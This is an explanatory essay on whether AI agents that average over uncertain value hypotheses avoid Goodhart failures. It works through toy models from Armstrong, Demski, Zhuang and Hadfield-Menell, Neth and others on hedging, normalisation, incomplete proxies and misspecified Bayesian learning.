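At face value, option C wins because theory 2 happens to use larger numbers. After the rule divides theory 2's values by ten, B wins, and it is nearly the best option under both theories.

Equal ranges can create another way for one theory to dominate, even when the agent thinks that theory is very unlikely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving ten billion people to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist theory that sorts options into permissible and forbidden. If the two theories have equal ranges over all possible options, one forbidden lie is as bad as forcing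 ten billion people to live in agony, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to protect her family. The same is true even if she lowers the 1% to 0.000001%.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of an option's value from the mean. Variance depends on all the options rather than just the two extremes. Suppose there are 100 options. A promise-keeping hypothesis gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. A welfare hypothesis gives 10 to one option, −10 to another, 0.5 to 49 of them and −0.5 to the remaining 49. With equal ranges, breaking a promise counts as much as losing 20 points of welfare. With equal variances, it counts as much as losing about 3. If an agent has a 10% belief in the promise-keeping hypothesis and a 90% belief in the welfare hypothesis, breaking a promise to gain one point of welfare has an expected gain of 0.9.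 The expected loss is 2 with equal ranges and 0.3 with equal variances, so the agent keeps the promise under the first method and breaks it under the second.

They argue for giving theories equal variance because this gives each theory "equal say". A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision. If each option is one axis of a graph, a theory's distance from the nearest such indifferent theory corresponds to its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence. A separate argument, based on how much a small increase in a theory's probability would improve the decision by that theory's own standard, leads to the same method.

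The method makes the choice depend on how the agent counts its options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two versions with no morally relevant difference changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling. An automated planner that drafted many versions of one plan could shift the balance between hypotheses in this way. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size that its versions must share, but somebody has to choose the sizes.

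Rescaling also requires choosing which options to count. The book tentatively favours the options at hand, because nobody can survey every conceivable one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to normalise across all the decisions an agent might face. They show that rescaling separately for each decision can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, a cycle that no single utility function could produce. Rescaling once for all decisions avoids the cycle, but the agent is then maximising one fixed average again, so Demski's question still applies.

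Equal influence is also the wrong aim when the hypotheses share a common unit. If two hypotheses differ only in whether fish can suffer, a point of human welfare presumably means the same under both, and more is at stake if fish can suffer. Normalising would discard that difference in stakes.

### A mixture can learn, but a fixed proxy cannot

Defenders can reply that a mixture differs from a fixed proxy because its weights change with the evidence. Suppose that before choosing between X and Y, the agent hears a remark that is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under either wrong one. The probability of the true hypothesis rises from 0.4 to 0.57, the average for Y falls to 6, and the agent picks X. An agent given the original average as a fixed goal would still pick Y. The one-line identity holds for fixed beliefs, so it does not make these two agents equivalent over time.

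At any one moment, an updating agent uses the same weights for every plan, so it never prefers a plan that is worse under all its hypotheses. This can fail if the weights depend on the situation and therefore differ between plans. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an agent should take into account, for example, that consequentialist theories assume an ability to predict consequences that agents often lack. They show that a rule with such adjustments can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the agent to prefer one option to another if it is better under every theory. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and 2 under two theories, and plan B is worth 9 and 1. If the agent weights the theories 0.2 and 0.8 when judging A, but 0.8 and 0.2 when judging B, then A averages 3.6 and B averages 7.4, so the agent prefers B even though A is better under both theories.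 Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures.

Learning answers Demski's objection only while useful evidence keeps arriving. He agrees that uncertainty will lead the agent to investigate, but expects diminishing returns. Eventually the agent may have no way to get evidence that distinguishes the remaining hypotheses, or getting it may take too much effort. The agent then acts on the average of those hypotheses, and optimises it as hard as it would any other utility function.

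Evidence about people's choices may not settle the units either. Two versions of a hypothesis that differ only in scale rank all options identically. Unless the observation model makes the reliability of people's choices depend on the size of the stakes, both versions predict the same behaviour, so observing behaviour cannot shift probability from one to the other.

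## When averaging makes an agent hedge

The agent in the paperclip example spent all its wire on one product because the hundredth paperclip was worth as much as the first. Armstrong built his defence of averaging around this point. He argues that an agent may be right to ignore a hypothesis it considers almost as likely as its leading one. If people dislike the result, they know something about human values that they haven't told the agent.

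His simplest case is a robot that can stay put or move one square left or right each turn. One reward function gives 1 for each turn in the left square, and another gives 1 for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second, and it cannot learn any more. To maximise expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever.

Armstrong says this only looks like a Goodhart failure. Suppose someone wants the robot on the right and has to pick its rule before finding out which function it will consider more probable. If the robot follows the more probable function, this person has an even chance of getting the full reward. If it shuttles back and forth, they get a reward on one turn in four, because it earns nothing while crossing the middle. Longer stays on each side bring that share closer to a half but never above it. Someone who wants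 the robot on the left would reason the same way, so both would agree in advance to have it follow the more probable function, although one of them will regret it later.

This argument assumes that the true function is as likely to come first as second, which Armstrong thinks is often false. Proxies tend to be simpler than what people want, so a prior that penalises complexity will push the true function down the ranking. He says that averaging alone would then be foolish, and recommends raising the true function's probability or, failing that, making the robot divide its effort more evenly.

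### Diminishing returns

Armstrong then makes each further turn in a square worth slightly less. After n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He also has the robot discount future rewards, so that it cannot put off visiting one of the squares forever. The robot now keeps returning to both squares as long as neither has probability zero.

With natural logarithms and odds of 9 to 1 in favour of left, the robot stays on the left for at least about 3,000 turns before it first tries the right. At 99 to 1, it stays for more than 10⁴² turns.

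A commenter worried that the rate at which returns diminish would be hard to infer, and that the slowest candidate rates might dominate the average. A small calculation supports this worry. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the reward is on the left and gives a 10% probability to returns not diminishing at all. Another turn on the left is then always worth at least 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. A turn on the right is worth at most 0.05, so the robot never leaves the left.

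As with the stapleclip, a good enough compromise can make the robot hedge even when returns do not diminish. Armstrong adds a square that pays 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right one. Its average of 0.60 is higher than the left square's 0.501, so the robot chooses it. If he instead adds a square that pays 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right one, the robot chooses that square for its average of 0.70, at the expense of the right function.

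### Five known variables and a thousand others

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* applies diminishing returns to a problem closer to human values. There are 1,005 variables, such as happiness or beauty, that people might care about. All start at 0 and none can be negative. The agent knows five that people do care about. It also knows that they care about exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each variable's value is the square root of what the agent invests in it.

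An agent told to maximise the average of the five known variables invests 200 in each. This raises each one to √200, or about 14.1, and leaves all the other variables at 0.

Suppose instead that the agent maximises the expected average of all 105 variables that matter. Let k be the value of each of the 5 known variables and u the value of each of the 1,000 others. Setting a variable to v uses v² of the budget, so 5k² + 1,000u² = 1,000. Each of the other variables has a one in ten chance of mattering, so the expected average is (5k + 100u)/105.

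Under the best plan, an extra dollar brings the same expected benefit whichever variable it is spent on. Raising a variable slightly costs an amount proportional to its current value, and the expected benefit is a tenth as large for an unknown variable, so the agent sets u = k/10. The budget then becomes 15k² = 1,000, which makes k about 8.2 and u about 0.8. Two thirds of the money now goes to variables that probably don't matter.

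Armstrong's last version treats human value as fragile, meaning that losing one important thing can ruin the whole. Utility is now the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. Neglecting one unknown variable has a 10% chance of ruining the outcome, and spreading the saved resources over the other 1,004 variables brings only a tiny gain. The agent does best to treat all 1,005 alike, which puts each at √(1,000/1,005), just under 1. The table shows how each plan does by both standards.

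| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each other variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known five | 14.14 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.16 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second agent hedges because of the square root. If value rose in direct proportion to investment, money would always do ten times as much good in a known variable, and the agent would again leave the thousand unknown variables at 0. A weaker curve gives very little protection, since if value were investment to the power of 0.9, each unknown variable would get one ten-billionth as much money as a known one. A minimum makes the third agent spread its money even when returns are constant.

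Hedging has a price. An agent that knew which variables mattered could raise all 105 to about 3.1.

### When some variables cost more

In the table, the agent that maximises the average also scores fairly well on the minimum. It no longer does when Armstrong makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", so that each needs 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. An agent that maximises the expected average raises a stiff variable to only about 0.02, a fortieth of the value an ordinary unknown variable reaches.

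With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one is almost 99%. If value is fragile, the averaging agent's plan is then almost certainly worth 0.02. An agent that maximises the expected minimum would raise every variable to 0.62.

Armstrong describes a gradual change in this last agent. When there are few stiff variables, it mostly neglects them and hopes none of them matters. By the time there are 40, it treats all 1,005 variables as if they mattered. This change does not appear in a recalculation at the stated cost, because the agent raises the stiff variables as high as the rest from the start. It appears if stiff variables cost 1,600 times as much, which would follow if the factor of 40 divided the variable's value instead of the investment. The utilities Armstrong plots for the averaging agent also seem to use another scale, falling from about 0.13 to 0.12, while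 the average over 105 variables falls from 1.17 to 1.13.

At the higher cost, an agent with a single stiff variable sets it to 0.07 and all the others to 0.99, accepting a 10% chance of a terrible result. The minimum describes what people value under each hypothesis, but the agent still averages over its hypotheses instead of planning for the worst one, so it can take this risk.

### Fear of Goodhart failures as information

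Armstrong concludes that people's fear of Goodhart failures is evidence about their values. They would not expect a world with twice as much friendship and no fun to be as good as one with both. If an agent's hypotheses treat value as the sum of friendship and fun, its designers have left out something they know. Armstrong thinks they should include that knowledge in the hypotheses before giving up on maximising expected utility.

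The idea that value is fragile comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that human value has several dimensions and that losing even one of the critical ones could make the future worthless. Commenters disputed this, and one who defended the reasoning left open whether people have such critical values. An agent might therefore have to treat fragility as uncertain too.

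The next table shows what happens if it does, using Armstrong's model with 40 stiff variables at the stated cost. The agent divides its probability between the hypothesis that utility is the average of the variables that matter and the hypothesis that it is their minimum.

| Probability that value is fragile | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown variable | Each stiff variable |
|---|---|---|---|
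| 0 | 8.27 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 1/10 | 8.22 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 1/2 | 6.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

An agent that assigns fragility a 10% probability barely changes its plan, while one that assigns it 50% protects the stiff variables fairly well. These figures assume that a point of the minimum counts as much as a point of the average. Nothing in the model justifies that weighting, and a different one would change the middle rows.

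Armstrong would also accept a "soft-min", a smooth function that depends mostly on the lowest values, in place of a strict minimum. It would still make the agent hedge, but would allow it some trade-offs. He was thinking of such a function when he objected to Demski's one-half rule. Demski was not sure he wanted to make assumptions about resources, and preferred to rely on the overlap between hypotheses.

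In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski also mentions a rule that makes an agent hedge without changing the hypotheses. The agent raises each hypothesis's utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. A plan worth 0 under any hypothesis with nonzero probability scores 0. With 100 units of wire and odds of 51 to 49, this agent makes 51 paperclips and 49 staples.

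Maximising this product is the same as maximising the average of the logarithms of the utilities, so the rule treats every hypothesis as if returns diminished steeply near zero. Multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a positive constant no longer affects the choice, which removes the problem of units. But adding a constant to them does, so someone has to choose the zero point for each hypothesis. Demski himself expected the rule to have its own problems.

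### Knowing only that the proxy fails

In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asks how much an agent gains from knowing only that maximising its proxy is harmful. The proxy is V, the true utility is U, and the error W is U − V. If the agent's prior is symmetric, so that any error is as likely as its opposite, the errors average to zero, the expected value of U is V, and the agent maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts.

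Now suppose the agent learns that the policy that maximises V gives less true utility U than some default policy. Since U = V + W, switching from the default to the V-maximising policy must lower the error W by more than it raises V. This rules out about half or more of the possible errors. The remaining errors no longer average to zero, so the agent stops maximising V alone.

Armstrong's example is a factory where the proxy counts straight pieces of metal and people want nails. Suppose the default policy makes 10 pieces, all nails, while the maximising policy makes 100 pieces, of which 5 are nails. The error (true value minus proxy) under the second policy is −95. A symmetric prior considers +95 equally likely, which would make the output worth 195. Armstrong points out that a goal giving this value would be very strange, since it counts each piece twice and subtracts the nails. Once the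 agent knows that maximising does worse than the default, it can rule out the +95 and will prefer the 10 nails.

A commenter objected that the agent will look for a different policy with a very high proxy score. If a policy that makes 99 pieces has an error unrelated to the one the agent was warned about, its expected value is still 99, and the agent picks it. The warning protects the agent from similar policies only if the agent knows how errors are related across policies. Armstrong had already conceded that the restriction is not enough to find a good goal without other information.

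Another commenter showed that an agent can know much more than this and still not know when to stop raising its proxy. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y can be at most 20. If x starts at 2 and y at 10, utility is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the spare resources and lifts utility to 30. Raising it to 20 reduces y to 0 and lowers utility to 20. The agent may know that its proxy leaves out one term and that both terms draw on a limited pool, but the right place to stop also depends on how much the missing term is worth and how much of the pool is already in use.

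### A prohibition as an example

An agent can get richer information from the corrections people give it. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, considers an agent that switches to the most similar plan its designers forgot to forbid when they forbid a bad one. His robot has to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. At first it runs over babies. When its designers add a penalty for that, it avoids them and smashes vases instead.

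Armstrong would have the robot treat the penalty for crushing a baby as one example of people not wanting something crushed. From other examples, the robot learns that people value about one object in six, roughly a tenth as much as a baby. Suppose it loses 120 points for crushing a baby and 1 point for each extra step. The penalty for crushing an object that people value is then 12 points, so the penalty for crushing an unknown object is 2 points on average. The robot will therefore take one extra step to avoid an unknown object, but not three.

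People may underestimate how much they will mind objects being crushed. In Armstrong's example, they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, and finally one in six, although in hindsight they value one in three. The robot extrapolates from these increases to one in three. Crushing an unknown object now carries an average penalty of 4, so the robot takes the three-step detour.

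This robot is careful even without diminishing returns or fragile value because, unlike the robot in Lavaland, it assumes that crushing things can do harm but no good.

Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how the system would correct an error if its designers had given something harmful a value of zero with complete certainty. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped. Dai also objected that an agent that never resolves its uncertainty would keep using resources on things people don't want. Armstrong acknowledged this loss but said it may be worth accepting to avoid a probable disaster, especially if each extra resource adds less to what people value.

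### Objections to the 2018 model

Several commenters doubted that Armstrong's 2018 model would carry over to the real world. One pointed out that raising one variable can lower another, as when a civilisation strip-mines a forest for energy. Armstrong answered that the limited budget already captures some of this, since money spent on one variable can't be spent on the others, and that the agent could model more complicated trade-offs in a similar way.

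Another commenter said that the model covers neither extremal nor causal Goodhart. Armstrong replied that if designers expect optimisation to change how the known variables relate to what people want, and include that expectation in the utility function, the agent will behave more conservatively. This approach helps with changes that somebody has foreseen.

A commenter described people who notice that the agent is pouring resources into a variable and divert some for themselves. Asked how the model deals with such adversaries, Armstrong answered, "It doesn't, not really." He said the same about human values that change over time. His later post on prohibitions explains why an AI differs from an employee who games a target. The employee has other goals, and a complicated target gives him more ways to cheat, whereas an AI whose goal is the uncertain utility function has no separate interest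 to serve. This argument addresses the agent's own motives but doesn't explain how the agent would handle people who divert its resources.

No one answered the last objection, that there are too many variables for an agent to do the calculation. In the toy model, about 10¹⁴⁰ different sets of variables could be the ones that matter. The agent can avoid going through them only because the unknown variables are interchangeable apart from their cost, and real values are not interchangeable in this way.

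### What the agent knew in advance

The agent in this model also starts with a lot of information, because it knows that people want each variable to be high if they care about it at all. Armstrong asks what would happen if the agent suspected that a variable mattered but didn't know in which direction. If people are equally likely to want each unknown variable high or low, the version that maximises the expected average loses its protection, because the expected gains and losses from raising the variable cancel out. The agent then puts 200 into each known variable and nothing into the others, as it did when it ignored them. If three quarters of the variables that matter are ones people want high, each unknown variable gets a value of about 0.6, compared with 0.8 when the agent is sure of the direction.

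The agent also has to know which variables are fragile. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong notes that miscategorizing a variable can itself cause a Goodhart failure, for instance if the agent treats something people need as something they would merely like more of. In his 2018 model, an agent that makes this mistake leaves the stiff variables at 0.02.

Armstrong acknowledges that this knowledge would be hard to collect. He considers adding his own criticisms of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But he doesn't see how to turn those criticisms into a compact utility function, and he expects that people with more time would think of others. An AI would therefore need a process that looks for likely human objections and adds them automatically. He suggests that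 similar processes could examine human minds to find out which variables matter. This matters because the toy model was given its list of 1,005 variables, and hedging across that list does not protect a variable missing from it.

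## Values that no hypothesis mentions

Armstrong's agent protected a thousand variables that might matter because all of them were on its list. Suppose people also care about a variable that isn't on the list, which starts well above zero and competes for the same budget. The agent has no reason to spend anything on it and gains by taking resources away from it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that in a simple model, such an agent takes all the resources it can from the missing variable.

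### The theorem and its proof

In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. People want more of every feature, but each increase uses limited resources. The agent's proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. If the agent keeps improving the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level.

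To prove this, suppose the final state left a feature missing from the proxy, such as beauty, above its lowest level. The agent could then reduce beauty slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase happiness would raise the proxy. The final state therefore did not maximize the proxy, and the agent would not have stopped there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. At the proxy's maximum, revenue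 and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, for a total of about 14.1, whereas a feed with 5 of each would total 20.

Instead of a single proxy, an uncertain agent maximizes a mixture, which is an average over its value hypotheses. If no hypothesis includes beauty, changing beauty doesn't change the mixture. The mixture still rises with every feature that is good under some hypothesis. The theorem therefore applies unchanged, and the uncertain agent reduces beauty to its lowest level, just as an agent certain of its proxy would.

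Updating does not help, because it only changes the weights on hypotheses that all ignore beauty. Planning for the worst hypothesis does not help either, because the agent can improve the outcome under every hypothesis by sacrificing beauty and spreading the freed resources over all the features its hypotheses do mention.

The theorem depends on the features competing for resources. If beauty uses no resources that happiness needs, the agent has no reason to reduce it, and if people cannot be happy without some beauty, the agent has a reason to keep it. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes. Neth points out that other forces might stop the agent from reducing the missing features all the way, but thinks it unwise to count on this.

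Neth notes that the results still hold when the facts are uncertain, if each number in the list stands for the expected level of a feature. This reading leaves out people who care about how features vary together, such as those who want beauty most when happiness is low.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Reducing a feature to its lowest level may be worth it if the other features gain enough, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition that guarantees harm. Neth calls this condition Compactness. Loosely, it means that if the world keeps changing in any one direction, either resources eventually run out or utility eventually falls below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when this holds, optimising an incomplete proxy can make things arbitrarily bad, provided some feature missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

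Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain actual failures. In his own example, which satisfies Compactness, true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. If the world starts with 2 of each, true utility is 4, and an agent that maximises happiness alone raises true utility to 4.25. Beauty cannot fall below 0, which limits the damage the agent can do.

Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Suppose an S-shaped curve converts x + y into a number between 0 and 1. This changes neither the best state nor the state that the proxy leads to, so the same failure occurs. But utility can no longer fall below 0, no matter how far the agent reduces beauty, so Compactness fails. (The condition ignores the features' own lower limits.) He adds that bounded utility functions are preferable anyway,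 since unbounded ones cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest attainable true utility has at least one missing feature above its lowest level. Together with the theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy does not maximise true utility. Maximising the proxy may still improve on the present, as it does when the world starts with 2 of each.

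Actual Balance requires that some missing feature is now above its lowest level, and that every attainable state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the present state. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. If the world starts with 3 of each, true utility is 6. The best attainable state without beauty is worth 4.25, so the condition holds. Optimising the proxy then leaves people 1.75 worse off than doing nothing and 2.4 worse off than in the best attainable state. By Neth's reckoning, it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 in utility to find the true utility function and maximise that instead.

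Marklund and colleagues also use inaction as a baseline. They imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent did nothing, the grid would keep running as before, and if it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. In such cases people can keep what they have by not optimising.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem already implies that the missing feature falls to its lowest level, and the condition adds that this outcome is worse than the present. Neth defends the condition by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, perhaps for reasons nobody has measured. The condition is harder to satisfy for an agent with a broad hypothesis class than for one with a single proxy, because it requires a feature that is missing from every hypothesis but matters enough for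 its loss to outweigh every possible gain. Adding hypotheses makes such a feature less likely, although Neth warns that even a large set of proxies can omit what people cannot measure.

### A true hypothesis with a low probability

An agent can also neglect beauty when one of its hypotheses does mention it. Adding probabilities to Neth's example shows how much weight that hypothesis needs. Let q be the probability of the true hypothesis, under which utility is x + y, and give the rest to the hypothesis that only x matters. The agent maximises

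q(x + y) + (1 − q)x = x + qy.

Under the best plan, the last bit of resources brings the same expected gain whether the agent spends it on happiness or beauty. A small increase in x costs an amount proportional to 2ˣ, and a small increase in y costs an amount proportional to 2ʸ but is worth only q times as much. The agent therefore sets 2ʸ = q × 2ˣ. It uses all its resources, so

2ˣ = 20/(1 + q) and 2ʸ = 20q/(1 + q).

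Beauty cannot be negative, so this solution requires 2ʸ to be at least 1, and therefore q to be at least 1/19. If q is smaller, the agent reduces beauty to 0 and true utility to 4.25, exactly as if it had never considered beauty.

When the probability q of the true hypothesis is above 1/19, the agent keeps some beauty, and true utility is x + y = log₂(400q/(1 + q)²). At q = 10%, this is about 5.05. Doing nothing gives a utility of 6, which the agent matches when 4q² − 17q + 4 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1/4, where the agent chooses x = 4 and y = 2. If q is below 25%, people would have been better off leaving the agent switched off.

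A low probability is still better than none when a great deal is at stake. Suppose beauty could fall below 0 without limit. With q at one in a thousand, the agent would stop at a true utility of about −1.3, and with q at one in a million, at about −11.3. Each halving of a small q lowers this utility by about one point. With q at zero, the agent would never stop reducing beauty. This protection relies on the loss from each addition of happiness rising steeply as the agent adds more. If each addition caused the same loss, a hypothesis with a low probability could have no effect.

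Evidence can also raise the probability of an unlikely hypothesis. Suppose q starts at one in a thousand, and the agent hears independent remarks that are each nine times as likely if beauty matters as if it doesn't. Two remarks raise q to about 7.5%, and a third raises it to about 42%, enough to beat doing nothing. But an agent that acts before hearing the remarks still reduces beauty to 0.

### Proxies that mention everything

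The theorem covers only proxies that leave something out. Neth lists other kinds, such as proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that can have errors like these. In one of their models, the world has finitely many states, and people and the agent both score each state from 0 to 1. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough always brings human value down to its lowest level. If people score no state as a perfect 1, some catastrophic proxy is wrong about only one state. If people score some states as perfect and use at least three different scores, the number of errors needed is one more than the number of perfect states.

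One example is a railway junction with two switches. People score the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9 and a crash at 0. The agent's scores match theirs except that it scores a crash at 1, so it causes one. This shows that such a proxy can exist and pass a strict test of overall agreement, but not how often training would produce one.

Uncertainty about which scores are right could help this agent avoid the crash. Suppose it assigns probability w to the human scores and 1 − w to the mistaken ones. The crash then has an expected score of 1 − w, while the best state has an expected score of 0.9 because both sets give it that score. The agent avoids the crash as long as w is above 10%. If no hypothesis scores the crash below 0.9, no choice of probabilities will prevent it.

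### Learning when the truth is missing

When the truth is not in the agent's hypothesis class, evidence cannot move its probabilities to the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior instead concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the process that produced them.

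The hypothesis that best predicts people's choices may be a bad one to optimise. Suppose people care about happiness and beauty, but beauty is at stake in only one of every twenty choices that the agent observes. One hypothesis leaves out beauty. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to what people choose when beauty isn't at stake and 0.1 when it is. A rival hypothesis includes both values but also tidiness, which people don't care about, and this makes its predictions less sharp. It assigns 0.8 to what people choose every time. After 1,000 choices, an agent that began with even odds favours the hypothesis without beauty by about 2,750 to 1. Acting on that hypothesis removes all beauty, whereas the rival would only have wasted some effort on tidiness.

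The posterior may also fail to settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that more than one hypothesis may survive, and that the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over the survivors. For example, suppose a person values happiness and beauty equally and chooses each half the time. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that only happiness matters and that only beauty matters. Each predicts that the person will choose the favored value three times in four.

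Each choice then multiplies the odds by three in one direction or the other. After 100 choices, it would be unremarkable for one value to have been favored ten more times than the other, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1. The agent would be almost certain that only one of the two values matters, and with enough further choices it would become almost certain that only the other one does. If it had ignored the evidence and kept its even odds, it would have given both values equal weight, which is what the person wants.

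Bayesian updating can fail to favour a good hypothesis even when it is in the class. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated each point by tossing a coin. On heads, the horizontal position was a random number between −1 and 1, and the vertical position was pure noise around 0. On tails, the point was exactly at the origin. Their hypotheses were polynomial curves up to degree 50, all with the false assumption that the noise was the same everywhere. The best hypothesis was a flat line at 0, and it had substantial prior probability. After 100 points, the posterior still favoured curves that wiggled and predicted new points badly. Without the points at the origin, ordinary updating worked well.

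They fixed the problem by raising each observation's likelihood to a power of about 0.4, which makes each observation count for less. They caution that it is not yet clear whether similar failures occur in real data. In their example, the agent had the right curve but the wrong model of the noise around it. An agent that misreads human behaviour could lose a good value hypothesis in the same way.

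*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian updating limits an agent's prediction error even when the true hypothesis is missing from its class. Measured by the logarithm of the probabilities it assigns, the agent's total error can exceed that of any hypothesis in the class by only a fixed amount, which is smaller for hypotheses with a higher prior. This guarantee covers only predictions of what the agent observes. The agent can still badly estimate hidden quantities, including true utility, since it observes only what people say and do. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that works with sets of probability distributions, aims for guarantees that hold without realizability, the assumption that the class contains the truth.

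### Defining the truth into the class

Armstrong proposed to secure realizability by defining the desired utility function as the output of a procedure. In his comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he based this procedure on a set of "normative assumptions", which determine how each observation about a person should change the agent's estimate of that person's values.

He also argues that the designers need not foresee every problem. People's preferences about their own values are often conditional, so the procedure only has to recognise something as a problem when it comes up.

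This guarantees that the output is in the class, but whether the output is what people value depends on the normative assumptions. The agent cannot discover a mistake in those assumptions by updating, because the output is correct by definition. If the procedure never picks up evidence about beauty, its output will leave beauty out and the theorem will still apply. In a passage that Demski quotes, Armstrong acknowledges that people may also have uncertainty about their values that no one can put into the agent's model, because it concerns things that are currently unimaginable.

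Demski suspected that a theory of learning without realizability would make the procedure more robust. The procedure could then work without an enormous class of hypotheses, which designers may not be able to provide. He added that he had not fully absorbed Armstrong's idea and might change his mind.

### Whether a true utility function exists

More fundamentally, Demski questions whether people have a utility function at all. If they have one that the agent cannot represent, he sees no clear guarantee about how well the agent will do. If they don't have one, he finds it unclear how even to ask how well the agent will do. Cross and colleagues report a related dispute. Some researchers argue that maximising a reward can fully describe human preferences, while more recent work challenges this under particular formal definitions.

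This doubt weakens the case against proxies less than it weakens the proposed solution. Minimal Balance requires only that some attainable states are best. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, and Neth allows that ordering to leave some pairs of states unranked. A person who cannot say whether a little more happiness would make up for a little less beauty may still be sure that the present is better than any world with no beauty. That judgment is enough to conclude that an agent that ignores beauty will eventually make things worse by that person's standards.

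To average over hypotheses, the agent also needs to know how much better one state is than another under each hypothesis, in units it can compare across hypotheses. If people have only a partial ordering of states, many different utility functions fit it equally well, and there is no fact about which one is correct. The agent can still maximise an average, but there are no true utilities for its estimates to match on average.

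### A hypothesis that something else matters

Designers who suspect that their list of hypotheses is incomplete could add one more, that something else matters, and give it a probability of, say, 20%. But this hypothesis doesn't specify how good each plan would be if it were true, so the agent can't use it to choose a plan. It also doesn't specify how likely each remark or choice would be if it were true, so the agent can't learn about it from what people say and do.

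If the designers assign the same utility to every plan under this hypothesis, it has no effect on what the agent does. It also has no effect if they treat the unknown value as equally likely to gain or lose from any change, because the gains and losses cancel out.

Adding a hypothesis about a missing value does affect the agent if the designers assume that change is probably bad for whatever they left out. Suppose the agent in Neth's example, which otherwise thinks only happiness matters, starts with happiness and beauty both at 3. Suppose also that under the extra hypothesis, leaving the world alone is worth 6 and any change is worth 0. If r is the probability of this hypothesis, leaving the world alone averages 3(1 − r) + 6r, and maximising happiness averages 4.25(1 − r), so the agent leaves the world alone if r is above about 17%. If the designers had valued the present at 12 instead of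 6, about 9% would have been enough, and they know nothing about the missing value that would help them choose the right number. An agent that leaves the world alone for this reason would also turn down changes that increase both happiness and beauty.

A finer rule would hold the missing features at their current levels and let the agent improve the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this restriction, a suitable proxy measures true utility exactly. With beauty fixed at 3, the agent could raise happiness to about 3.58, for a true utility of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But the agent would have to know to hold beauty fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to limit an agent's effects on a large and unknown set of features.

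People can also extend the list as they go. In another version of the model, a person gives the agent a new proxy at regular intervals. An agent that destroys a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness can still do serious harm between updates, so in the worst case the person's best option is to switch it off immediately. If the agent wastes no resources and each proxy covers the features people currently care about most, small enough steps improve the world. Neth objects that choosing these proxies requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and people used proxies because they could not do that.

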